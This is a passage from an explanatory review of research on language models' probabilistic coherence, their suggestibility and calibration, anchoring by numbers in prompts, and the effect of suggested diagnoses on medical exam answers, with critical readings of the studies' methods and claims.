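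Later models do much better. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which Americans estimated probabilities for the 2020 presidential election shortly before the vote. They ran GPT-5 553 times, each time giving it one participant's age, sex, education and home state and asking it 78 questions. The probabilities of Trump and Biden winning the same state should add up to 1. People's sums were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. For the four possible combined results in two states, people's sums were off by 1.25 and GPT-5's by 0.001.

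The design made the two-way check easy, however. The prompt included GPT-5's last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 judged Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, the earlier number was still in the prompt, so it could subtract that number from 100. Depending on the random order within each block, the prompt may also have included some of the related answers for the four-way check. GPT-5 did worse on a rule it couldn't satisfy just by subtracting. In 18.8% of its judgments of two events happening together, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone, compared with 58.5% for people.

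*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ruled out such help by asking every question in a separate conversation. The study tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some items describe a machine with exactly one of three faults and ask about each fault separately, as in the car example. Others ask whether a news source is careful or careless. The median deviation of the totals from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model, so these models showed no general tendency to inflate the probability of whatever the question named. However, the median could be this small even if a minority of items had large errors, and many items had only two possibilities, for which support theory also predicts a total of 1.

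Potash's main test was the law of total probability. It requires a direct answer to match the one obtained by splitting the question into cases:

P(X) = sum over all cases z of P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Given their track records, the correct probability that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. A coherent direct answer for the probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

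GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its case-by-case answers by 0.08 in log-odds on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, at 0.37. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its case-by-case answers, while Gemini's tended to be lower. This is a weaker test of the effect of naming than the simple sums, because the questions about each case also name the plant's closure, so inflation that affected both sides equally would cancel out. Large mismatches were still useful as warnings, because in every model the answers with larger mismatches tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62.

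Potash's models and GPT-5 could reason before answering. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and Jev returns probabilities instead of text. A model that works through the alternatives before giving a number is in effect answering a question about all of them, even if it was asked about only one. This may be why the newer results look so much better, but none of these studies compared the same model with and without reasoning. Among Potash's models, those that reasoned longer were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol was at least as coherent as DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly 17,000.

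### Claims the model knows little about

In most of these tests the prompt supplied the evidence, and the election was a famous event. Naming a possibility may matter more when a model has little other information. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use the term "suggestibility" for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. For example, a model that has never come across the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also to the claim that he was born in 1990.

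In one experiment, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then judged each candidate in a separate prompt. The researchers added up the token probabilities of "yes" across each question's candidates. A model that could tell when it didn't know an answer would reject every candidate, so its totals should be near 0 on the questions it got wrong. Some were, but the wrongly answered questions had a higher mean and median total than the correctly answered ones, with a long tail of very high totals. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on a harder set of questions.

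One question was how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered two, with 100% confidence. The correct answer is three. In separate prompts, the model also gave 100% to one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years, and 80% each to five and ten. After a small correction for overlap, these confidences added up to 9.56, or 956%.

A pull towards one half can't produce answers of 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that the answers may not be strictly irrational, since each prompt contains a different claim, whose presence could count as evidence. But that evidence would have to be very strong. If the ten candidates were equally likely beforehand, raising each from 10% to 96% would be justified only if prompts named a candidate more than 200 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If half the answers that people submit for checking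 are right, a model that knows nothing else should say 50%.

Li and colleagues' tests differ from the GPT-4.1 test in two ways that could explain why their totals stayed so much closer to 1. Their prompts included a text to judge and stated that exactly one of three labels applies, whereas the GPT-4.1 prompts named a single candidate and gave no evidence. No experiment has yet varied these two conditions separately.

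### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the same totals to correct the answers. They assume that the prompt multiplies the model's underlying confidence in each rival claim by roughly the same factor. If the rivals form a partition, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so the total of the stated ones equals the factor. Dividing by it recovers the underlying confidence:

corrected confidence = stated confidence / total stated confidence

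In practice, the rival answers overlap, so a small separate model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another gives each rival two weights. The first is lower when other rivals mean the same thing, and the second is lower when the rival is compatible with the original answer. Each rival adds its confidence, multiplied by both weights, to the total.

In one example, the question was what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", with a confidence of 1.00. It judged the rivals as follows:

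| Rival | Stated confidence | Weight for uniqueness | Weight for contradiction | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
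| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Adding the 1.00 for the gun brings the total to 5.91 before rounding, so the corrected confidence is 1.00/5.91 = 0.17. The two jars of pickles together count as roughly one rival answer, and the secret weapon hardly counts, because a gun is a secret weapon. The original answer was arguably right, since the reference answer is "a machine gun". But certainty was still unjustified, because the model gave a jar of pickles just as much confidence.

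The full method, DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), averages this corrected confidence with the share of repeated open answers that agree with the original one. The prompts for those open answers don't mention any hypothesis. The researchers compared the methods by *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. They also tried asking the model for ten guesses with probabilities in a single prompt.

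| Model | One answer at a time | Ten guesses in one prompt | One at a time, divided by the total | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.341 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.538 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.338 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.535 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

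Dividing each separate judgment by the total reduced the error in all six models, while asking for all the guesses at once in a joint list reduced it in three and increased it in three. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a joint list hides the problem, because a model can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic without having more information about the answer. Part of the difference comes from how the probabilities were obtained, since the joint list used written numbers and the other methods used token probabilities. When the researchers used written numbers for the separate judgments as well, dividing by the total still beat the joint list for the two Qwen models, but not for Llama or Gemma.

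The correction can be badly wrong if it counts claims compatible with the answer as rivals. One test claim was that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*, which Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 0.49. One of the generated "rivals" was the same claim with the title misspelled, which Qwen3-8B gave 0.81. The method assigned this rival a contradiction weight of zero and corrected the original claim's probability to 0.33. Counting it as a true rival would have lowered the result to about 0.22, although the two claims agree. Without the overlap weights, Qwen3-8B's calibration error on the trivia questions rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than with no correction.

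If the model fails to list rivals it would have rated highly, the total is too small and the corrected confidence stays too high. The method never divides by less than 1, because a low total may only mean that the list lacks the right answer, so it would leave Qwen's total of 0.71 in the three-label test unchanged. When a model gives high confidence to almost every answer, the result depends mainly on the length of the list. GPT-4.1's confidence in two years for the mufti falls to 0.10 with nine rivals, but would fall only to about 0.17 with the first five.

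Even with a perfect partition, dividing each answer by the total may not recover the underlying probabilities, because naming may not multiply every probability by the same factor. Suppose the underlying probabilities for the battery, the starter motor and the fuel line are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and that naming a cause doubles its odds, as in the earlier support theory example. The separate answers are then 0.75, 0.46 and 0.18, which total 1.39. Dividing by the total gives 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. These add up to 1, but the battery's probability is six points too low and the other two are each three points too high.

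Jhang also tested asking about three options that covered every possibility, both separately and together. Generating the options together and then rescaling their probabilities reduced one measure of error, but the study did not confirm that accuracy improved.

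## Numbers placed in the prompt, and where they act in the network

A prompt sometimes includes a number with the possibility it names, as when a driver asks, "Is there more than an 80% chance that it's the battery?" In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's estimates moved towards a number they had just been shown, even though they could see it was random. Researchers have since run many versions of that experiment on language models, mostly asking for quantities such as weights and prices instead of probabilities. In some versions the number has no effect, and in others the model repeats it almost exactly.

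### A comparison question or an irrelevant number

Most of these experiments use one of two designs. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) presents SynAnchors, a dataset of 100 questions that covers both. In 60 of the questions, the model compares a quantity with the anchor before estimating it. For example, the researchers ask whether the world's commercial avocado growers use more or less than 10.85 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the model answers only "Higher" or "Lower". They then ask how much water the growers use, without mentioning the anchor, and the model replies with a number. In other runs the anchor is 3.65 billion. The true value is 6.9 billion.

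Suppose the median estimate is 8 billion after the high anchor and 5 billion after the low one. The anchoring index is then

(8 − 5) / (10.85 − 3.65) = 3 / 7.2 = 0.42

so the estimates are 42% as far apart as the anchors.

Each of the other 40 questions comes after an irrelevant number and doesn't ask for a comparison. One prompt reads "The slot machine stopped on 114. What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" Another mentions 939 socks in a drawer before asking how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest. Huang and colleagues compared the model's answers with those it gave without the number.

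A slot machine's number is unrelated to pelicans, so any shift in the estimate towards it is an error. A shift after the comparison question is harder to judge, because someone who asks whether avocado growers use more than 10.85 billion cubic metres presumably thinks they might. The anchors in these 60 questions also lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that knew nothing about avocados would often do well to stay close to them.

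Huang and colleagues put most questions to each model 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

| Model | Average index, comparison question | Questions anchored, comparison question | Questions anchored, irrelevant number |
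|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

In people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Irrelevant numbers affected the larger models much less than the small ones. Qwen3's 5% is only 2 questions out of 40, about as many as would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The average indices probably overstate the anchor's effect, because Huang and colleagues averaged the indices without their signs, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counted as if it had moved towards it.

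According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways of introducing them into a prompt. An earlier grade can also be an anchor. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models changed their scores when the prompt included an earlier grade.

### Knowledge and confidence

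An anchor has little effect on a model that knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about general-knowledge quantities and about invented ones, such as figures for made-up commodities. The study varied whether the prompt announced an anchoring experiment and which personality, if any, it assigned. In all six combinations, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general knowledge. On invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Announcing the experiment did not reduce anchoring on invented quantities, and without an assigned personality the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01.

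Bose points out that the anchor is the only information the model has about an invented quantity, so repeating it may be rational. On 3 to 4% of the invented items, the model instead responded to an implausibly small anchor with an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

A standard formula for combining two estimates shows how both results could come from one sensible rule. Suppose the model's own estimate is x, with a typical error of σₓ, and it treats the anchor a as a second, independent estimate with a typical error of σₐ. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the best combination is

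estimate = (1 − w) · x + w · a, where w = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₐ²)

Raising the anchor by 1 raises the estimate by w, so w is also the anchoring index. It is close to 0 for a familiar fact, where σₓ is close to 0, and close to 1 for an invented quantity, where σₓ is very large. If the model's own estimate is typically off by 10 (σₓ = 10) and the anchor by 20, w is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. A number from a slot machine can be off by any amount, so w should be 0 however uncertain the model's own estimate is.

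People typically show an index of about 0.5 on questions they know something about, and Bose suggests that gpt-oss-120B lacks this partial reliance on the anchor. Bose can't establish this from the experiment, because it has not yet included questions the model knows only partly. The median could also be 0 even if the anchor affected a sizeable minority of the general-knowledge questions.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied irrelevant numbers, for which w should always be 0. They used six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the values set by training). In one example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79, then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They computed the probabilities the model assigned to nine fixed answers between 64 and 79, rather than letting it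 write an answer.

They defined the model's confidence as the highest of these nine probabilities when the prompt didn't mention a slot machine. They measured the anchor's effect as the amount of probability that moved between answers, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities. Across 50 questions, when confidence was one standard deviation higher, 0.04 to 0.05 less probability moved. Once the analysis included confidence, the distance between the model's original estimate and the truth made no reliable difference to how much probability moved.

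This partly fits the formula, because a model can weigh an anchor only against its confidence in its own estimate. But even an unsure model should ignore a number from a slot machine, and these models did not.

Part of the link with confidence may come from measuring changes in probability instead of log-odds. Suppose an anchor doubles the odds of one of the nine answers. If the model had spread its probability evenly, that answer's probability rises by 0.089, from 0.111 to 0.200. If the model had given 0.92 to a different answer and 0.01 to each of the others, the same doubling adds only about 0.01. Confident models would then appear more resistant even if the anchor had changed their log-odds by the same amount. An analysis in log-odds could show whether they are actually more resistant. Either way, low confidence is a useful warning that an irrelevant number might change the answer.

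High anchors also had larger effects than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, high anchors raised the average estimate in 78 to 86% of cases, while low anchors lowered it in only 50 to 64%. Much of the change that low anchors caused in these models was therefore not towards the anchor.

### Whether stronger models anchor less

Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason before answering. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun found nearly the opposite in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with anchoring hints consistently biasing the stronger models. Differences in what the models knew and where the numbers came from help explain the conflict.

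Stronger models know more facts, so they should be harder to sway on questions of general knowledge. Bose cites Pagliaro (2026), which tested eight models and also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. But knowing more facts doesn't help with invented quantities, and it helps little with SynAnchors, whose creators chose questions that models were unlikely to know the answers to. Some of these questions have no correct answer, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket.

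The hints in Lou and Sun's experiments included facts and expert opinions, according to Huang and colleagues. A model that judges evidence better may be right to follow such hints more consistently. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have seemed immune to anchoring if tested only with random numbers, and strongly anchored if tested only with numbers from a reliable source.

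Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, instructed models playing sellers in negotiations to use anchoring against buyers, and found that models are influenced much as people are. But here too, a high opening price can be real evidence of what a seller will accept, so a buyer who offers more in response isn't necessarily making a mistake.

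The choice of method also affects the conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) used anchoring to show how much freedom researchers have. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchors, three ways of delivering them, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of nominally the same test, and the paper warns that such choices can lead to divergent conclusions.

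Reading only written answers can also hide an effect. In a pricing test from *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the index was about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while each of the other models gave the same price in every run, whatever the anchor. A model that always writes the same round number gets an index of 0, even if the anchor changed the probabilities it assigned to different prices.

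### Crediting parts of the prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) computed the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%" in six small open-weight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to detect changes that written answers miss. In one prompt, Valencia-Clavijo told the model that a spinner had stopped at a number (10 or 65), asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for a guess. There were ten such prompts, counting variations in the question and the anchors.

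The higher anchor usually raised the probability-weighted average answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, or an index of about 0.13. The index in the wheel-of-fortune experiment was 0.36, but that figure comes from a single question. Llama-2-7B's results varied the most, and the higher anchor sometimes lowered its average answer.

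Valencia-Clavijo then estimated the number's own contribution using Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for a guess, and the number. Including or omitting each part gives 16 prompts, which form eight pairs that differ only in whether the number is present. The number's Banzhaf value is its average effect on an answer's log-probability across these pairs. The better-known Shapley values average the same effects but give more weight to the pairs in which all or none of the other parts are present.

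These values often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, the high anchor usually raised the estimate, but the number's Banzhaf value was often lower for the high anchor than for the low one. The mismatch may come from the calculation, since Valencia-Clavijo averaged the values over all 101 possible answers. If an anchor makes every percentage more likely by the same factor, this average rises but the estimate does not change. An anchor that makes high percentages slightly more likely and low ones much less likely lowers the average while raising the estimate.

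Four of the eight pairs also omit the request for a guess, so they measure how the model continues a text fragment, not how it responds when asked for an estimate. The method only shows how changes to the prompt affect the output, so it can't locate the computation in the network through which the number changes the answer.

### Restoring one internal state at a time

To find where a number in the prompt acts in the network, researchers have to intervene in the network while it runs. The models discussed here are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. In every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents what the network has computed about that token so far. Attention modules pass information from one token's state to another's, and feed-forward modules, also called MLPs, process each token's state separately.

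Huang and colleagues applied causal tracing to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They first ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the input for important words, such as the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one token's state in one layer to its value from the normal run. If this brought the model's next-token probabilities closer to those of the normal run, the restored state had carried information that the answer depended on.

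Restoring the states of the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" made a difference in the early layers but very little after the middle of the network. The subject of the question mattered at least as much as these words. The model's earlier reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no influence. The anchoring effect therefore seems to come from the wording of the comparison question, including the number, rather than from consistency with the earlier reply.

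Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and mainly happens early in the network, but their causal tracing shows only when the attention modules copy information about the anchor to later tokens. That information may have its main effect in later layers. Once it has been copied, restoring the anchor's own state has little effect, even if the copied information keeps affecting the answer until the last layer. The experiment also used only ten questions and one model, so it can't show whether other models work the same way.

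### Mapping the connections

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared the base version (trained only to predict text) and the instruction-tuned version of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days, and the prompt mentions a slot machine that stops on 15 or 49. A control prompt replaces the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

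They measured the difference between the logit of the correct option and that of the option matching the anchor. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Anchors reduced this difference in all four models. The average reduction ranged from 0.12, for the Llama base model with low anchors, to 7.10, for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with high anchors. The ratio of the correct option's probability to that of the anchor option therefore fell by a factor of about 1.1 in the first case and about 1,200 in the second.

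The effect on the average estimate was smaller. The gap between the shifts after high and low anchors was 34% of the range of options for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 25% for the Qwen base model, and 8 or 9% for the Llama models. The options run from the low anchor to the high one, so these percentages roughly equal anchoring indices of 0.34, 0.25 and just under 0.1.

With fewer answer options, the same model given the same numbers could appear to show the opposite of anchoring. When the instruction-tuned Qwen model had only two options, a high anchor lowered its estimate by 42% of the range and a low anchor raised it by 11%.

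To find the pathways involved, Owusu and colleagues treated the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections between them. For each edge, they estimated how much the correct option's lead would change if the edge carried the signal from the anchored prompt instead of the one from the control. They used gradients, which predict the effect of small changes, because testing every edge separately would take too long.

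They then checked the estimates with actual runs. They kept the highest-ranked edges as they were in the control run, gave the rest of the network the values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the lost lead returned. They averaged this recovery over sets of different sizes to get a score, where 1 is best. The best ranking of edges scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while rankings of whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71, so a small set of specific edges explains the effect better than a few "biased" components do.

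In the Llama models, the important edges started mostly in the earlier layers, which fits what Huang and colleagues found. In the Qwen models, they were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so the location of anchoring varies even among models of similar size.

High and low anchors act through largely the same edges. About two thirds of the top 5% of edges were the same for both, and a set selected for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning made a larger difference. In the Qwen base model, the top 5% of edges for low anchors restored 92% of the lost lead, but a set of the same size selected from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. A repair designed for a base model could therefore fail in the instruction-tuned version that people use.

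We also don't know whether these pathways are specific to anchoring. The control prompt contains no number, so the comparison may have identified the connections that a model uses whenever it matches a number in the prompt to an answer option, as it must when reading a price from a receipt. If so, disabling them would also remove this useful ability, much as disabling the weights behind sycophancy made models accept fewer valid corrections. Repeating the analysis with a relevant number in the prompt would help settle this.

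We can't learn much from these results about the strongest models, which barely react to random numbers. Their networks may never carry such numbers through to the answer, or a later step may cancel the effect. Outside researchers can't check which, because causal tracing and circuit analysis require access to a network's internal states, which the companies do not give them. The studies also examined only a single answer token or the start of an answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between reading an anchor and giving its estimate, and could correct for the anchor at any point.

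### Whether the bias is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim that anchoring is mathematically unavoidable in language models that process text in sequence. In these models, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, a restriction known as causal masking. For an anchor a that comes before a question q, and an estimate ŷ, their theorem states that

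I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the estimate and the anchor for a given question. It measures how much knowing the anchor reduces our uncertainty about the estimate, and is 0 if the anchor makes no difference.

The proof starts from the fact that attention weights are positive, so the hidden state of the question picks up something from the anchor. Wu and colleagues then approximate the effect of this contribution as linear and conclude that some of it must reach the estimate. That doesn't follow, because later layers can discard what earlier layers pick up. A transformer that answers "42" to every question satisfies the theorem's conditions on attention and masking, yet its answers contain no information about the anchor. The theorem is therefore false as stated. A useful model could also be a counterexample, since it would only have to ignore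 the irrelevant number and could still use the rest of the prompt.

Wu and colleagues also estimate the minimum for a typical model by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and by 2 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), which gives 3.2 nats. But if the anchor is equally likely to be either of two numbers, as in a typical high-and-low experiment, the model's estimate can't contain more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about it. Wu and colleagues call their figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is more than four times this maximum, so no measured value could reach it.

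The argument barely depends on the model reading in sequence. It only requires the question to attend to the anchor, which also happens in a network that reads in both directions. If the proof worked, it would apply to every word in the prompt, relevant or not. It also wouldn't show that the estimate moves towards the anchor, since mutual information is positive even when the estimate moves away, as it did for the Qwen model with two options.

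Two further theorems concern the order of information. The first is that order affects the output for at least one input, but this theorem assumes that the output depends on position. The second is that removing order effects exactly, by averaging over every possible order, takes a number of runs that grows factorially with the number of items, so ten items would need 3,628,800 runs. This limits the use of averaging, but it doesn't rule out training a model to be less sensitive to order.

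The experiments in *Bias by Necessity* are more informative than its proofs. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models that are now old and reported anchoring rates from 38% for Mistral-Large to 51% for Llama-3-70B. They also moved the anchor through the eight sentences of a passage and found that a curve of declining influence explained most of the variation between positions. These results are evidence that those models were anchored and that the anchor's position mattered, but they can't show that anchoring was unavoidable.

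They also derived the prediction that, in people, moving an anchor from after the background information to before it would strengthen anchoring by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations. They report an effect of 0.52 among 289 participants, but the average scores they give (0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23) imply an effect of about 0.79. The effect went in the predicted direction, but its size appears to be above the predicted range.

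Newer models provide a more direct test. Random numbers had almost no effect on the GPT, Claude and Gemini models Jhang tested. The median index on general knowledge was 0 for gpt-oss-120B, a transformer with causal masking.

Results on order are similar. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the order of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. In the passive condition, order had no detectable effect on nine of ten models. In the active condition, where the models chose which documents to open, it affected nine of the ten, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Several of these models made most of their errors in runs where they never opened the document with the right answer. For them, order seems to have mattered because it influenced what they read, so explaining the effect doesn't require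 a theorem about attention.

None of these tests can rule out a tiny influence on the token probabilities, because a written estimate changes only when the influence is large enough to alter a digit. Every word in a prompt may well have some influence that is hard to eliminate, but one that leaves the answer unchanged is much weaker than the anchoring Wu and colleagues measured in older models.

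## Suggested diagnoses in medicine

A patient who asks a model about chest pain may add that it's probably heartburn. Even without a number, the remark could shift the model's diagnosis towards heartburn, as an anchor shifts a numerical estimate. Researchers usually study such remarks with medical exam questions, because each question has a known answer. They name a wrong option in the prompt and count how many more questions the model gets wrong.

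### One sentence added to an exam question

One question from a set based on the US medical licensing exam describes a 68-year-old man and asks for the most likely underlying cause of his condition. The model is given a list of lettered options and replies with one letter. A second version keeps the same facts about the patient but adds a sentence after the question: "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as A: Renal artery stenosis, based on past cases." Renal artery stenosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the kidneys, is a wrong answer.

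*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a benchmark built from 1,273 such questions. It adds one of seven sentences to a question, each imitating a bias that affects doctors and naming a wrong option. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the questions correctly without an added sentence. Its score fell to 62.5% with a sentence saying that most colleagues believed the wrong answer ("false consensus"), but only to 72.5% with one saying that GPT-4 had initially been confident of the wrong answer ("confirmation"). The paper reports the second drop in percentage points, as 0.2%, but the first relative to the original score, as 14.0%. In points, the first drop was 10.2.

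The weaker models did much worse. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 10.4% when the prompt included the sentence about what doctors most frequently diagnose. Guessing among four or five options would get 20 to 25% right, so the sentence seems to have drawn the model to the named option rather than just confusing it.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on eight newer models. The table compares four of them with GPT-4. The first row gives the percentage of correct answers without an added sentence, and the other rows give the change in percentage points when a sentence is added. X stands for the wrong option.

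| Added sentence | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| Most of your colleagues believe X | −10.2 | −4.6 | −5.3 | −0.2 | −19.9 |
| Doctors most often diagnose X | −10.0 | −9.2 | −4.5 | −3.4 | −25.1 |
| You recently diagnosed X in a similar patient | −4.8 | −5.0 | −4.2 | −1.7 | −10.0 |
| Your hospital has been using X for ten years | −4.8 | −9.8 | −3.0 | −2.3 | −13.3 |
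| Herbal remedies for X are common in the patient's culture | −4.6 | −7.0 | −4.6 | −2.2 | −10.1 |
| The patient is convinced that it is X | −2.9 | −4.1 | −3.6 | −0.4 | −12.0 |
| You are initially confident of X | −0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 | −3.2 | −10.5 |

On average, the seven sentences lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and by 14.4 points for DeepSeek V3. Part of this gap could reflect knowledge rather than resistance to suggestion. As with anchors, a shift in log-odds that would change an unsure model's answer can leave a confident model's correct answer unchanged. But knowledge can't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-4.1-mini started at 80.0%, close to DeepSeek V3's 77.5%, and lost only 4.4 points on average.

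GPT-4's results suggest that the colleagues' authority mattered much more than the mere mention of a wrong answer, since the model was hardly affected when that answer was supposedly its own first idea. The newer models' results don't confirm this. For o4-mini, the supposed first idea lowered the score by 3.2 points, and the colleagues' opinion lowered it by 0.2. The wording may also matter, because "initially confident" hints that the confidence was misplaced.

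Several of the sentences, such as the one about colleagues' opinions, also provide some evidence. The sentence about herbal remedies only names a disease, without anyone claiming that the patient has it, but it still lowered every model's score. The models may have had some reason to react even to this sentence, since exam writers seldom mention irrelevant diseases.

### Correct and incorrect suggestions

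All the suggestions in BiasMedQA are wrong, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that resists them would also resist correct ones. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both correct and wrong suggestions. In their simulated consultations, copies of GPT-4.1 played a doctor, a patient, a specialist and a source of test results. The doctor talked to the patient for ten turns and could then consult the specialist for up to five.

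Another copy of the model, which knew the correct diagnosis, wrote a suggestion to the doctor. The researchers inserted it at a turn where the doctor's leading diagnosis had changed sharply in an earlier run without suggestions. The suggestion named a specialty and a group of diseases, such as dermatology and cysts of the skin, with or without reasons. Without a suggestion, the doctor got 50% of the cases right.

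| Suggestion | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 60% |
| Incorrect | 48% | 48% |

In Liu and colleagues' results, correct suggestions added 6 or 10 points and incorrect ones removed only 2, which is a single case out of about 50. These figures don't support their conclusion that the system was just as sensitive to misleading suggestions as to helpful ones. We would expect this asymmetry if the doctor checked each suggestion against the symptoms.

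In one transcript, the doctor did check the incorrect suggestion, which was that the patient's confusion, fever and stiffness pointed to viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The doctor agreed that this was worth considering. But because the patient had long taken haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, the doctor also kept the correct diagnosis, neuroleptic malignant syndrome (a dangerous reaction to such drugs), as a strong possibility.

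In the same experiments, however, an incorrect suggestion during the conversation with the patient lowered accuracy from 60% to 32% in a set of 25 cases, whether or not it came with reasons. That is a difference of seven cases, which shouldn't be dismissed but is too few to estimate the effect precisely.

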